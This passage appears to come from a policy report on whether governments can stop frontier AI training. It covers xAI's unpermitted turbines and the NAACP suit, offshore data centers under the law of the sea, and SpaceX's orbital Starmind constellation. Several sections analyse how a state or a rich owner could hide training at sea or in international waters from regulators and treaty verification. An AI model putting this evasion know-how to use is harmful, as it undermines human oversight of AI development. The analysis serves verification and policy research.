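Judge Debra Brown refused both requests. On 19 October she let the Justice Department join the case but found no plausible reading of the Act that would let the department dismiss a citizens' suit on its own authority. She considered the national security argument irrelevant. On 30 October she rejected all three of xAI's arguments and held that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules. The NAACP still has to prove its factual claims, but xAI has lost its main legal defence, at least in her court.

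Arnold & Porter's *Court Rejects Government’s Power To Dismiss Citizen Suits* (2026) points out that both October decisions raise questions for a higher court. On 30 November the government asked for permission to appeal (Setty, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*, 2026).

Mississippi has not changed its position. MDEQ's spokesperson told Mississippi Today that the agency takes the opinion seriously but is not a party to the case, so the order does not bind it (La Nación, *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*). In November the state's Permit Board held a two-day hearing on the separate permit for the 41 permanent turbines and upheld its earlier decision (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

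When Judge Brown ruled on 30 October, the request for an injunction was almost six months old and she had not yet decided it. In that time, an operator using every chip at a site this large for training could complete about a dozen runs of Grok 4's size.

### Penalties and revenue

Even if the NAACP wins, the penalties may be too small to deter anyone from doing the same again. The Clean Air Act allows a civil penalty of up to $124,426, adjusted for inflation, for each day of each violation. The total depends heavily on what counts as one violation. The permit requirement applies to the whole plant, which favours counting one violation per day, but emission standards apply to individual turbines, which favours counting one for each turbine. The Act's wording allows either, and the court in Mississippi has not yet had to choose.

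The relevant comparison is with the site's revenue. In May 2026 SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for computing capacity at the two Colossus sites. Either company can end the contract on 90 days' notice.

| Violations counted per day | Maximum penalty per day | Maximum per year | Anthropic pays the same amount in |
|---|---|---|---|
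| 1 (the plant) | $124,426 | $45 million | just over a day |
| 27 (the turbines in the complaint) | $3.4 million | $1.2 billion | 30 days |
| 69 (all temporary turbines) | $8.6 million | $3.1 billion | 76 days |

The mismatch is somewhat smaller than it looks in the table. Anthropic's payments are revenue, not profit, and also cover Colossus 1, where the remaining turbines have a permit. On the other hand, the penalties are maximums. A judge has to consider the company's good faith, among other things, and xAI can produce a letter from the state regulator as evidence of it. The judge also has to consider what the company gained by breaking the law, which supports a higher penalty.

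An owner deciding whether to wait for a permit would compare the penalty for running turbines without one to the cost of leaving chips idle. A 1 GW site costs $8.5 billion a year in Epoch AI's model, and the owner has to pay $7.6 billion of that, or about $21 million a day, even when the chips are idle. If two-fifths of the site had no power, the idle part would cost about $8 million a day, more than twice the maximum daily penalty for 27 turbines. A company that cared only about money would therefore run the turbines and pay the penalty.

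xAI's record on water permits fits this calculation. At a meeting in July 2026, MDEQ found out that the company had begun building on about 30 acres in Southaven without the permits that protect streams from construction runoff. Its inspectors concluded that work on one of the two properties had started around the beginning of the year. MDEQ threatened the maximum penalty of $25,000 a day, and SpaceX has warned its investors that the total could reach $6.1 million. The data center planned for the land would cost $20 billion, more than 3,000 times as much.

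A company cannot simply pay and keep operating under a shutdown order, as it can with a fine. This makes the injunction the most important request in the NAACP's case, and it is why the Justice Department's intervention was so valuable to xAI.

### Other companies with their own power plants

Generating power on site is no longer unusual. Fifty-nine American data centers plan to generate their own electricity, with a combined capacity of about 90 GW, according to data from the research firm Cleanview that Jagran's *नई गवर्नर के सख्त नियमों से पहले SpaceX का बड़ा कदम* takes from the Financial Times. About half of that capacity is in Texas. Microsoft, for example, has a 20-year agreement with Chevron for 2.67 GW of gas power in west Texas, which would start in 2028 without a grid connection, according to UA.News' *SpaceX likely received first permit for a data center in Texas*.

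Running generators before getting a permit seems to be less common. At Hyperion, Meta's $50 billion data center in Louisiana, a regulated utility, Entergy, is building three gas plants and wants permission for seven more. In December 2025 the state's utility commission sped up the process by adopting a "Lightning Directive" that lets utilities skip the usual steps for showing that they have looked for the cheapest option. One commissioner complained that he and his colleagues received the text minutes before voting. WWNO's *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote* (2026) reports that three local groups have sued over the directive and want a judge to stop the 16 December vote on the seven plants.

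In Texas, SpaceX itself took the conventional route and applied for an air permit for 35 turbines with a total capacity of 748 MW, to power a planned $24 billion computing complex at Starbase, its rocket launch site. Texas had suspended such permits in September 2026 and resumed its reviews on 16 November. SpaceX's permit was among the first three the state then issued, weeks before a new governor takes office. She has promised to block approvals of all data centers until the legislature passes a law to protect Texans from them, according to TechRadar's *SpaceX plans massive $24 billion gas-powered Texas data center* (2026).

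xAI built before it had permits in Tennessee and Mississippi, but in Texas it applied for permits before building. This suggests that it takes whichever route is quickest under the local rules, and that a determined state agency could have made it wait in Memphis too. But a state that does so may lose the project. The head of ERock, a firm that sells generators to data centers, told reporters that Arkansas, Oklahoma and West Virginia are ready to take projects if Texas tightens its rules. He has a commercial interest in such projects, but the three states probably welcome his statement.

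Memphis may also be less exceptional than it looks. On 2 December the NAACP's president said the organisation was considering suing at least three other large data center companies, which he did not name, according to CNA's *NAACP eyes lawsuits against at least three AI companies*.

### Air rules and training rules

The rules xAI outpaced in Memphis were about air pollution. No American law required the company to get permission before training Grok 3, Grok 4 or Grok 5, and nobody has accused it of breaking a law on AI training at these sites. The Memphis case is evidence of how American institutions behave when a rich company builds quickly and the authorities object late or not at all.

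The site was easy to find. Residents could see and hear the turbines, SELC photographed them from small aircraft, and the NAACP counted them in satellite images. Satellites can also be used to roughly estimate emissions. Myers reports in *Study* that researchers using NASA satellite data put the Southaven plant's nitrogen oxide emissions since February 2026 at about 19 times the level anticipated in the state permit. An authority could use this kind of evidence to send an inspector to the right site, but not to determine what the chips inside are training.

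The failure was in enforcement. Both local regulators decided that no permit was necessary, and 15 months passed between the arrival of the first turbines in Southaven and Judge Brown's ruling that they were not mobile. A law on AI training could leave similar room for argument. California's SB 53, for instance, counts fine-tuning towards its threshold, so a developer could argue over whether a new model is a further stage of an old one. If the relevant agency accepted a generous reading, as MDEQ did, opponents would have to go to court, and they might not be able to, because only the attorney general can enforce SB 53. The case against xAI in Southaven exists only because the Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue.

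Enforcing the air rules would not necessarily stop a training run either. If the court shut down turbines that supplied two-fifths of the power at Colossus 2, and the company found no substitute, a run that needed two weeks at full power would take a little over three weeks. To stop the run, the court would need a law that let it order an end to the training itself.

With such a law, the government would have little difficulty halting xAI, because the buildings, the chips, the gas pipeline and most of the staff are in Tennessee and Mississippi, and the company is American. A federal judge who ordered a halt could send marshals to enforce it. xAI gained time because regulators agreed with it and the federal government took its side. An operator in the same place with neither advantage would have much less time.

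### One founder's capital

xAI is also an example of an actor that will matter elsewhere: a company whose founder controls so much of the capital that he can decide almost alone what to build and which legal risks to take. Musk has long held a majority of the votes at SpaceX. At most large companies, an executive who proposed to run a power plant without an air permit would have to persuade lawyers, directors and perhaps lenders. A founder with a majority can overrule or replace the directors, and he can accept years of losses for a goal that other shareholders don't share.

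Musk still needs other people's money to build at this scale. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, earned $4.4 billion from its operations in 2025, according to *Anthropic is paying SpaceX $1.25B/month and other things hidden in the S-1*, a summary of SpaceX's prospectus. At that rate, it would take more than eight years to pay for one 1 GW site at Epoch AI's price of $38 billion. SpaceX has also taken out a $20 billion bridge loan and rents capacity to Anthropic, a direct competitor. A government that wanted to stop such a project could pressure the lenders and Anthropic as well as Musk.

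Raising money from the public also forces a company to disclose information. The prospectus showed how much Anthropic pays and how far along Grok 5 was in training. The warning about water penalties reached investors two weeks before MDEQ released the details. A founder who paid for everything himself would not have to make such disclosures, and he could do this on a smaller scale. A cluster able to complete 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days costs at least $5.5 billion, and perhaps a hundred people have fortunes several times that size. They would have to sell or borrow against a large part of their shares, which is difficult to do quietly.

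A founder's personal control of a company does not remove any of the government's legal powers over it, and a founder usually has other businesses that need the government's goodwill. SpaceX needs federal licences to launch rockets, and the government is one of its main customers. But the government can also come to depend on the founder. Once the Pentagon relied on Grok, the Justice Department had a reason to defend the power plant that supplied it. A founder with no military customers could expect less help from Washington, and a court that wanted to stop his training run would have a single person to hold in contempt.

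## Data centers at sea

In Memphis and Southaven, xAI had to deal with neighbours, local regulators and a federal judge. A data center at sea has no neighbours, and far enough from the coast it is outside every state's territory. The two main designs that companies are pursuing are a sealed steel capsule on the seabed near the shore, with a cable for power and data, and a barge, ship or buoy that carries the servers on the surface. Seabed capsules are hard for a foreign government to find, but they sit in waters that a coastal state controls. Ships and buoys are visible to satellites but can leave those waters.

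### Hardware and announcements

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) collects the specifications of the main underwater projects. The first was Microsoft's Project Natick, which tested a single rack off California in 2015. From June 2018 to July 2020, Microsoft ran a steel cylinder with 864 servers 36 metres down off Orkney, in Scotland. The cylinder drew 240 kilowatts and had no AI chips. Less than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the usual rate on land. Microsoft attributed this to the dry nitrogen inside the cylinder and the absence of people bumping into things. It formally ended the project in 2024, probably because servicing or upgrading the servers meant raising the whole cylinder.

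China's Highlander, through its subsidiary HiCloud, is the only company now running commercial underwater data centers. It installed one commercial module off the island of Hainan in 2023 and a second in February 2025, each with about 400 servers. It eventually wants 100 modules there, with a combined speed of 2 × 10^18 FLOP per second. If that figure uses the same number format as the H100's 10^15 FLOP per second, the finished cluster would equal about 2,000 H100s and would take almost five months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

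HiCloud's newer site, near Shanghai, gets more than 95% of its power from an offshore wind farm. *World's First 'Offshore Wind Direct-Linked' Underwater Data Center Goes Online in Shanghai* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the site cost 1.6 billion yuan and has a planned capacity of 24 MW, of which the first phase provides 2.3 MW. The site officially entered operation in May 2026, according to China Daily's *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (2026). Part of the structure stands above the water. HiCloud has not disclosed which chips it uses. If it used all 2.3 MW to run modern AI chips, it could complete 10^25 FLOP in about four months.

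Two American start-ups have announced seabed capsules but have demonstrated little so far. Teague and colleagues found no independent evidence that Subsea Cloud operates any capsules. NetworkOcean planned to lower a 0.5 MW test capsule into San Francisco Bay for an hour, but two California agencies pointed out that the company lacked permits.

The floating data center with the longest record is a converted 1970s barge in Stockton, an inland port in California. MarineLink's *Floating Data Centers* reports that it has run for several years. The best-funded attempt to compute far from land is by Panthalassa, a company in Portland, Oregon. It builds large steel buoys in which waves push seawater up a tube into a reservoir, and the water then drains through a turbine to generate electricity. The buoys have no anchor or cable. They steer themselves, use their electricity on board and send results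 to land by satellite.

Peter Thiel led a $140 million investment in Panthalassa in May 2026 (Rogelberg, 2026, *Peter Thiel is leading investment in an ocean data center*). The company later raised $250 million at a valuation of $1.95 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *A Wave-Powered Data Center Will Soon Be Bobbing Around*. Other backers include the venture capitalist John Doerr. The company's first factory, in Vancouver, Washington, will have about 50 workers when fully staffed, according to KNKX's *Vancouver gets a factory for floating wave-energy data centers* (2026).

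This is a lot of money for very little computing power so far. Panthalassa tested prototypes at sea in 2021 and 2024. In December 2026 its newest buoy, Ocean 3, was still in final checks before launch. It will generate about 30 kW, enough for 20 to 30 H100-equivalents. Ocean 4, the first commercial version, should follow in 2027 with about 200 kW. In its announcement, Panthalassa describes a business in inference, which means running finished models for customers, not in training.

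Most other floating projects are designs or small trials:

- Mocean Energy, in Scotland, is aiming for clusters of up to 100 MW and a total of 1 GW within five years. Its trial unit generated about 10 kW, according to TechSpot's *The race to build AI data centers at sea faces rough waters* (2026).
- Seatrium, a Singapore shipbuilder, has an "approval in principle" for a 30 MW barge moored at a jetty, as Offshore magazine's *Seatrium and Mocean push offshore data center concepts* reports. This means that a ship-certification body has reviewed the concept, not that anyone has ordered the barge.
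- Mitsui O.S.K. Lines and Hitachi want to convert old ships into data centers that stay in port, the first of them no earlier than 2027, according to Maruccia in *Hitachi and MOL plan to turn retired ships into floating data centers*.
- Atomarine advertises barges of 75 to 100 MW, powered by gas at first and later by ship reactors, in Atomarine's *Offshore Power & Compute Infrastructure*.

The largest floating data center concepts reach 200 MW, according to *Floating Data Centers Move Toward Infrastructure Scale* (Chernicoff, 2026). Nearly all of the large ones would be moored in port or in coastal waters, and the projects meant for the open ocean are small.

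### The barge that was an art project

The best-known proposal for escaping AI regulation at sea came from Del Complex, which announced a barge for international waters on 31 October 2023, the day after President Biden signed his executive order on AI. Del Complex said the barge would carry 10,000 H100s, a resident population and a private security force, and would become a sovereign state. Tom's Hardware's *Del Complex Proposes Floating AI Data Centers in the Ocean* concluded that Del Complex, which called itself an "Alternate Reality Corporation" and sold hats and shirts, did not seem to be a real company. Data Center Dynamics' *Solar-powered AI barges loaded with GPUs proposed to bypass AI regulations* called the project possibly "a kind of satire" and reported that the magazine Vice had traced Del Complex to Sterling Crispin, an artist and programmer. The proposal was probably never a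 business plan, and there is no sign that anyone built a barge.

Some people took the barge proposal seriously anyway. John Carmack, a well-known programmer who runs an AI company, publicly asked how the barge's turbines and batteries would work together. The proposed size was also plausible, since ten thousand H100s could reach the EU's threshold in about a month.

### A frontier cluster on the seabed

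A more plausible operator of a data center at sea is a state that has signed an agreement to limit AI training and wants to break it secretly. Teague and colleagues studied whether such a state could run 100,000 H100s underwater.

Such a cluster would need about 150 MW, the same as on land, or up to 200 MW with denser new chips. That is 65 to 87 times the power the Shanghai site was using in May 2026, and six to eight times its planned capacity. Teague and colleagues still consider the power manageable, because undersea cables already carry a gigawatt. Cooling is easier than on land. Natick used only 3% of its power for cooling, whereas air-cooled data centers have historically used about 25 to 40% for cooling and ventilation.

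The network is harder to build. A standard design for only 8,192 chips has 292 switches, and each cable has to connect to the right one. Copper cables between racks reach about 3 metres, and the usual optical cables about 50. If each capsule held 2 MW, the cluster would need 75 to 100 capsules, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. Capsules at opposite ends could be several hundred metres apart, so some links would need longer-range equipment. All of this requires money and careful engineering, but it can be done with existing technology.

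Repairs are the main obstacle. On land, technicians constantly unplug and reseat transceivers (the small plugs that turn electrical signals into light), clean optical fibres and replace failed links. A nitrogen atmosphere makes chips last longer but does little for optical connections. If an underwater cluster were interrupted as often as Meta's Llama 3 cluster, its operator would have to raise capsules for repair or install a lot of spare equipment. Subsea Cloud claims it can retrieve its lighter capsules in 4 to 16 hours, but nobody has demonstrated this at scale.

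For a single training run, the lack of repairs may matter less than Teague and colleagues suggest. If servers failed permanently at the pessimistic rate assumed earlier for Meta's cluster, an unrepaired cluster would lose about 28% of them in 100 days, and a run planned for 100 days would take about 120. Network failures could make this worse, because one failed switch can cut off many servers. Low-communication training would help, since a failed capsule would only slow the run. A 2 MW capsule has room for about 1,300 H100s, with enough combined memory to hold a copy of a very large model. If this kind of training works at frontier scale, a state could finish one run without repairing any hardware, though it would still have to raise the capsules to use the cluster for years.

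### What gives a seabed cluster away

Once the cluster is running, its heat is unlikely to show up in satellite images. Teague and colleagues calculated how fast the water must flow to carry away 200 MW while warming by no more than 0.3 °C, which is within the sea's natural variation. They assumed that the water crosses a cluster 100 metres wide and mixes to a depth of 10 metres:

200,000,000 W ÷ (4,000,000 J per m³ per °C × 0.3 °C × 100 m × 10 m) ≈ 0.17 metres per second

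Coastal currents are usually faster than that. But in a calm inlet or lake, the surface could warm by 0.7 to 2.4 °C, enough to notice. This rules out the sheltered waters where secret construction would be easiest.

Underwater transformers also hum, at 100 or 120 hertz depending on the local grid. An underwater microphone would typically have to be within 5 to 20 km to detect them, so a foreign navy would have to place it inside the other state's territorial sea. Ships, pumping stations and wind farms hum at the same frequencies. The whole cluster would emit an estimated 127 to 147 decibels, less than the 156 decibels of one offshore wind turbine, so it would be particularly hard to pick out beside a wind farm.

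Construction is easier to see. Only about 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables that such a cluster needs. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot one that has switched off its transmitter. Teague and colleagues would also watch the yards that can build pressure-resistant hulls, since only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines. Watching the yards seems less useful, because existing capsules lie at most 36 metres down, where the pressure is a small fraction of what a submarine must withstand, and capsules filled with fluid at sea pressure need even less strength. Teague and colleagues themselves expect that mass production could remove the hull-building bottleneck. A state could also lay the cables as part of a real wind farm, or before any agreement was in force.

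The study concludes that only a well-resourced state could train frontier AI at sea, and that doing so would make sense only if concealment mattered more than cost or speed. Even then, a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building would be a better choice, because trucks could deliver the servers without attracting attention and technicians could walk in to repair them. This comparison is convincing even if repairs at sea are less of a problem than the study suggests, because a site on land also needs no cable ships.

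A seabed cluster is also easy to damage. A rival could cut the few cables it depends on, and it can be hard to establish who was responsible, as it was after the 2022 explosions on the Nord Stream gas pipelines.

### Whose law applies

The rules come from the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. The United States has not joined it but treats most of its rules as binding custom. The convention divides the sea into zones by distance from the coast.

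A coastal state is sovereign over its territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles (22 km). Foreign ships may pass through, but this right does not cover "any other activity not having a direct bearing on passage", and a moored barge is not passing through. The Shanghai site is 10 km from the coast, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Underwater data center linked to offshore wind farm off Shanghai coast*. It is therefore as subject to Chinese law as a building in the city.

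A coastal state's exclusive economic zone extends up to 200 nautical miles (370 km) from its coast. The zone isn't the state's territory, but Article 56 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea gives the state certain rights there, including the right to produce energy from water, currents and winds. Article 60 gives it the exclusive right to authorise and regulate artificial islands, as well as installations used for economic purposes. Anyone who anchors a data center in the zone therefore needs the coastal state's permission.

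Ships have much more freedom in the zone and mostly answer to the state whose flag they fly. Finnish prosecutors accused the officers of a ship registered in the Cook Islands of damaging undersea cables in Finland's economic zone. A Helsinki court applied the flag-state rule and decided that it had no jurisdiction, and the prosecutors appealed. Two shipping lawyers told Lloyd's List that the court could hardly have decided otherwise.

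A lot therefore depends on whether a floating data center is a ship or an installation, much as the case in Southaven depended on whether a turbine on a trailer was mobile. The convention defines neither term. In *Floating Sovereign Tech Island Paradises*, which treats Del Complex's claims as genuine, McDonough Monroy (2023) argues that a self-propelled barge might count as a ship. Panthalassa's buoys steer and propel themselves, but they also take energy from the water, so a coastal state could claim authority over them under Article 56 even if they are ships.

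The high seas lie beyond the economic zone, and no state may claim sovereignty over them. Article 92 of the United Nations convention requires a ship to sail under one flag and, with few exceptions, gives that state exclusive jurisdiction over it. Other states may not enforce their laws on board, as CCDCOE's *Law of the sea* explains. Article 94 obliges the flag state to exercise effective control over "administrative, technical and social matters", but nothing in the convention requires it to limit AI training. A data center ship could therefore train models without breaking its flag state's rules if that state has no law on training, and some countries compete for ship registrations by asking owners few questions.

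The rules for installations on the high seas are less clear. States are free to build them, and McDonough Monroy infers that each remains under the jurisdiction of the state that deploys it. Hutchins (2021) points out that the convention does not cover renewable energy devices there and considers regulation by flag states insufficient.

Del Complex imagined a barge that belonged to no state, which would be the weakest legal position of all. No state has recognised Sealand, a wartime platform off the English coast whose occupiers declared independence, and a barge would probably be treated the same way. Under Article 110, any country's warship may board a ship that it reasonably suspects of having no nationality, check its papers and search it. A ship that switches between flags for convenience risks the same treatment. McDonough Monroy concludes that all states could also enforce their laws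 on a stateless barge. Lawyers disagree about this because Article 110 covers boarding and inspection, not arrest or seizure. However, the United States does prosecute the crews of stateless drug boats, and the barge would have no flag state to protest on its behalf.

Governments could also create a new exception for AI, as they did for pirate radio, the unlicensed stations that broadcast from ships. Article 109 lets any state that can receive the broadcasts prosecute the people responsible, arrest the ship and seize the equipment. A similar rule for AI training would bind only the states that accepted it.

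Even if a ship's flag state is cooperative, other states have leverage over the ship through its owners' nationality and its chip supply, and it depends on a provider for its satellite link. A ship without a crew must also be controlled from elsewhere. Halog argues in *Exercising Flag State Jurisdiction over Land-Based Remote Operation Centres* that flag states must also supervise these control rooms, but may struggle to do so in another country. The country where the control room is located can send police there.

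### What could be at sea by 2030

The estimates below assume 40% utilisation and modern chips that need 1 kW per H100-equivalent, the same as at the 1 GW site used earlier for comparison.

| Cluster | Power | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 private wave-powered buoys on the high seas | 10 MW | 29 days | 4 years |
| Shanghai site at planned size, full of AI chips | 24 MW | 12 days | 20 months |
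| One private gas-powered barge | 100 MW | 3 days | 145 days |
| State cluster on the seabed | 150 MW | 2 days | 3–4 months |

To deploy fifty buoys, Panthalassa or a competitor would have to launch about one Ocean 4 a month from 2027 to 2030. The buoys could train a model together only if low-communication training worked over satellite links at this scale.

A rich private owner could use a ship's generators instead of waiting for wave power. A 100-day run at the EU's threshold needs about 3 MW, and large container ships already have generators of several megawatts for refrigerated cargo. Someone with about $110 million for a cluster, plus the cost of a ship, could attempt such a run on the high seas well before 2030. The obstacles would be buying the chips and keeping the hardware working in salt air and heavy seas.

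One large tanker could carry enough liquefied natural gas to power a 100 MW data center for the full 145-day run. Gas generators at 40% efficiency would burn about 500 tonnes a day, and a large tanker carries around 75,000 tonnes, which would last about five months. The generators would also have to handle sudden changes in demand. Genco, an executive at the ship-certification company ABS, writes in *Floating Data Centers* that training can make power draw rise or fall by 30 to 60% within milliseconds. Batteries can absorb much of this. He adds that oil and gas vessels have operated reliably in harsh seas for decades, though his company would earn money from certifying floating data centers.

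Such a barge would cost at least $3.8 billion at Epoch AI's price per gigawatt, not counting the hull and generators. Designing and building it would take two to three years, if MarineLink's estimate for floating data centers holds for one this large. To finish by 2030, the project would have to begin by about 2027, and a shipyard, lenders and chip suppliers would know about it. The most likely result is a barge moored near a country that welcomes it, where it would have the same legal position as a data center on land. A 100 MW cluster on the high seas by 2030 is technically possible but unlikely. If the largest training runs have grown tenfold by then, the cluster would need four years to match one of them.

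A state could reach 150 MW on the seabed by 2030 if it installed about two 2 MW capsules every month from now. Highlander has installed two commercial modules off Hainan since 2023. China probably has the shipyards and cable ships to go that fast, but the work would attract attention long before the cluster was complete. A cluster of a few tens of megawatts beside an existing wind farm would be much easier to hide, and could reach the EU's threshold in a week or two. A state also doesn't need the high seas to escape other countries' laws, since it makes the law on its own territory.

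## Data centers in orbit

Outer space, like the high seas, is outside every state's territory. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio links of American satellites, authorised SpaceX to build Starmind, a constellation of up to one million satellites that would serve as AI data centers. They would orbit at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 km, run on solar power and reach the ground through SpaceX's Starlink network. About 17,000 satellites of all kinds operate today, according to TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation*.

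### What the FCC authorised

TechRadar points out that the licence covers backup radio links for tracking the satellites and sending them commands, and is not a general approval of orbital data centers. The satellites will normally communicate by laser, which the FCC does not license. In a letter to the FCC on 29 May, SpaceX (2026) said that normally none of the satellites would be transmitting by radio. Much of the FCC's control over Starmind therefore depends on backup radios that SpaceX hopes never to use.

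The FCC requires SpaceX to have one satellite in operation by November 2033, 100,000 by November 2035, 500,000 by November 2038 and the full million by November 2040, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. A satellite counts only once it is working in its assigned orbit, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026). If SpaceX misses the deadlines, it loses the authorisation, as IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* (2026) reports.

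These terms are generous. American rules normally give an operator six years to deploy half of a constellation and nine to deploy all of it. SpaceX asked in its *Waiver Requests* to be exempt from these deadlines. The FCC refused, but extended them to twelve years for half and fourteen for the whole constellation.

The other main condition is that SpaceX must file a final debris plan before using its higher orbits, which start at 686 km. The FCC has already accepted its plan for satellites below 600 km, which will burn up in the atmosphere at the end of their lives. The condition won't hold the company back soon, because the table of orbits in its letter lists up to 199,880 satellites below 600 km, twice as many as it needs for the 2035 deadline. SpaceX must also report twice a year how many satellites are in orbit, how many have re-entered and how often they had to avoid a collision. None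 of these conditions limits what SpaceX may train in orbit or requires it to disclose what it trains there.

### What is in orbit now

The hardware in space is tiny by comparison. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a satellite with a single H100 in November 2025 and trained a very small language model on it. Google launched a test satellite for its orbital computing project, Suncatcher, in October 2026. It has four of Google's AI chips and 1,000 watts of solar power, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk’s 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan*. That could power about one H100-equivalent, which would take about 800 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

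China launched twelve linked computing satellites in May 2025, the first of a planned 2,800. It launched another computing satellite, Supercomputing-1, in September 2026. Jeff Bezos, whose company Blue Origin builds rockets, predicted in 2025 that gigawatt data centers would operate in space within 10 to 20 years.

### Satellites, tonnes and launches

SpaceX has shown a design for its first computing satellite, AI1. Tom's Hardware reports that it is wider than a Boeing 747 and has 120 kW of computing equipment. Its solar panels produce up to 250 kW, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. SpaceX told the FCC that each satellite would have a mass of 3,000 kg.

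A cluster with 1 GW of computing equipment needs about 8,300 satellites if each one powers 120 kW of it. Together they weigh 25,000 tonnes at 3 tonnes each, or 33,000 tonnes if the finished satellite weighs 4 tonnes. Some of the panels' peak output has to run the pumps, the lasers and the satellite itself, so dividing 1 GW by that output would underestimate the cluster at 4,000 satellites and 12,000 tonnes.

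The number of launches depends on how much Starship, the large reusable rocket that SpaceX is still testing, can carry. SpaceX promises a payload of at least 100 tonnes for the current version. The launch estimate in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) implies a more optimistic payload of about 200 tonnes. On each of two test flights in 2025, Starship released eight dummy satellites, roughly 16 tonnes in all, without entering a full orbit. The 1 GW cluster would take 125 launches at 200 tonnes, 250 at 100 tonnes and nearly 1,600 at 16 tonnes.

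SpaceX launched its smaller Falcon 9 rocket 12 to 16 times a month in 2025. At that rate, 250 Starship launches would take about a year and a half, but SpaceX isn't yet close to launching Starship that often. The Los Angeles Times article *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* reports that the company's launch tower caught the returning Starship on one test flight, but that the booster had exploded a day earlier.

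The table below uses the 120 kW and 3-tonne figures and assumes 1 kW per H100-equivalent and 40% utilisation. It also assumes that the chips lose no time waiting for data from other satellites, which is far too optimistic for the larger clusters.

| Satellites | Launches at 100 tonnes | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1 | 73 days | 10 years |
| 1,200 | 36 | 2 days | 100 days |
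| 8,300 (1 GW) | 250 | 7 hours | 2 weeks |
| 100,000 (2035 deadline) | 3,000 | 35 minutes | 29 hours |

One full Starship could therefore carry enough computing power to pass the EU's threshold in under three months, if 33 folded satellites fit inside. Satellites in low orbit last about five years, so SpaceX would have to replace 200,000 a year to maintain the complete constellation. That would take 6,000 launches a year, or 16 a day.

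### Heat and cost

Space is cold, but a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away. A satellite can only radiate it, at a rate that depends on the radiator's area, A, and its temperature in kelvin, T:

P = A × σ × T^4, where σ = 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per m² per K^4

AI1 has a radiator of 110 m². If both faces radiate at 370 K (97 °C), which Musk says AI chips can tolerate, the formula gives 234 kW, close to the panels' peak output. The real figure would be lower, because the formula leaves out imperfect surfaces and heat absorbed from the Earth and the sun. Cooling looks possible as long as the chips run hot.

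Cost is a bigger problem. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates how cheap satellites would have to be to compete with data centers on land. It estimates that a satellite needs 34 to 59 kg for every kilowatt that reaches the computers. SpaceX's figures work out to 25 kg, so its design is either unusually light or will end up heavier than planned.

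Turyshev takes the cost of infrastructure on land as $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. He finds that to match this, a satellite weighing 40 kg per kilowatt can cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kg to build and launch. A Falcon 9 launch alone costs about $3,400 per kg, which is 3.4 to 13.5 times that limit. Van Berkel expects Starship to lower the launch price to $200 per kg. Launching SpaceX's 25,000 tonnes would cost $5 billion at that price and $85 billion at Falcon 9's, compared with $38 billion for a complete 1 GW site on land, including servers.

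Free sunlight offsets little of this, because electricity is only about 7% of the annual cost of a site on land. A stronger attraction is that an operator in orbit needs no grid connection and no zoning or air permits. This could matter a lot to a company that has been in court since April over its turbines in Mississippi. But SpaceX has itself warned investors that orbital AI computing is unproven and may never become commercially viable, according to a Reuters report summarised in Satellite Today's *Daily News Feed* (2026).

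### Why training is harder than answering queries

A finished model can answer a query in seconds or minutes using at most a few racks of chips. Van Berkel expects that a single satellite, which has about as much power as one rack on land, will soon be able to do this alone. Each satellite could then handle its own stream of queries, and the distance between satellites would matter little.

In ordinary data-parallel training, thousands of racks have to average their results after every step. Van Berkel compared a 1 GW data center with 8,000 racks to a constellation of 8,000 satellites of 100 kW each. He assumed the satellites fly a few hundred metres apart, either in a flat sheet or in a cube of 20 × 20 × 20. Each satellite exchanges data with its nearest neighbours through lasers that carry 100 gigabits per second (Gb/s), the same speed as Starlink's.

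His main measure is bisection bandwidth, the amount of data that can cross the middle of the network each second. In the cube, 400 satellites face each other across the middle. Van Berkel also connects the cube's opposite faces, which doubles the number of links. Since 100 Gb/s is 12.5 gigabytes per second, the total is

2 × 400 × 12.5 GB/s = 10,000 GB/s, or 10 terabytes per second (TB/s)

The flat sheet manages only 2.25 TB/s. The data center on land, where thick bundles of cable run to central switches, has 28,800 TB/s.

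To estimate the effect on training, van Berkel takes a model with a trillion parameters that processes a million tokens per step. At six operations per parameter per token, a step requires 6 × 10^18 operations. His 8,000 racks do 2 × 10^21 useful operations per second, so the computing takes 3 milliseconds. (That speed is about five times the useful speed assumed for a 1 GW site in the table above, mainly because van Berkel counts faster, less precise number formats.) At 12 bytes per parameter, the racks or satellites also have to exchange 12 terabytes per step. This takes less than half a millisecond on land, where it can overlap with the computing, and 1.2 seconds in the cube. The satellites would therefore train about 400 times more slowly than the racks, or about 1,800 times more slowly if they flew in a sheet.

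Van Berkel calls his model crude and its result a rough indication. He concludes that cost-effective frontier training in orbit is not credible within two or three years, and that even ten years looks optimistic.

### How much of the loss would remain

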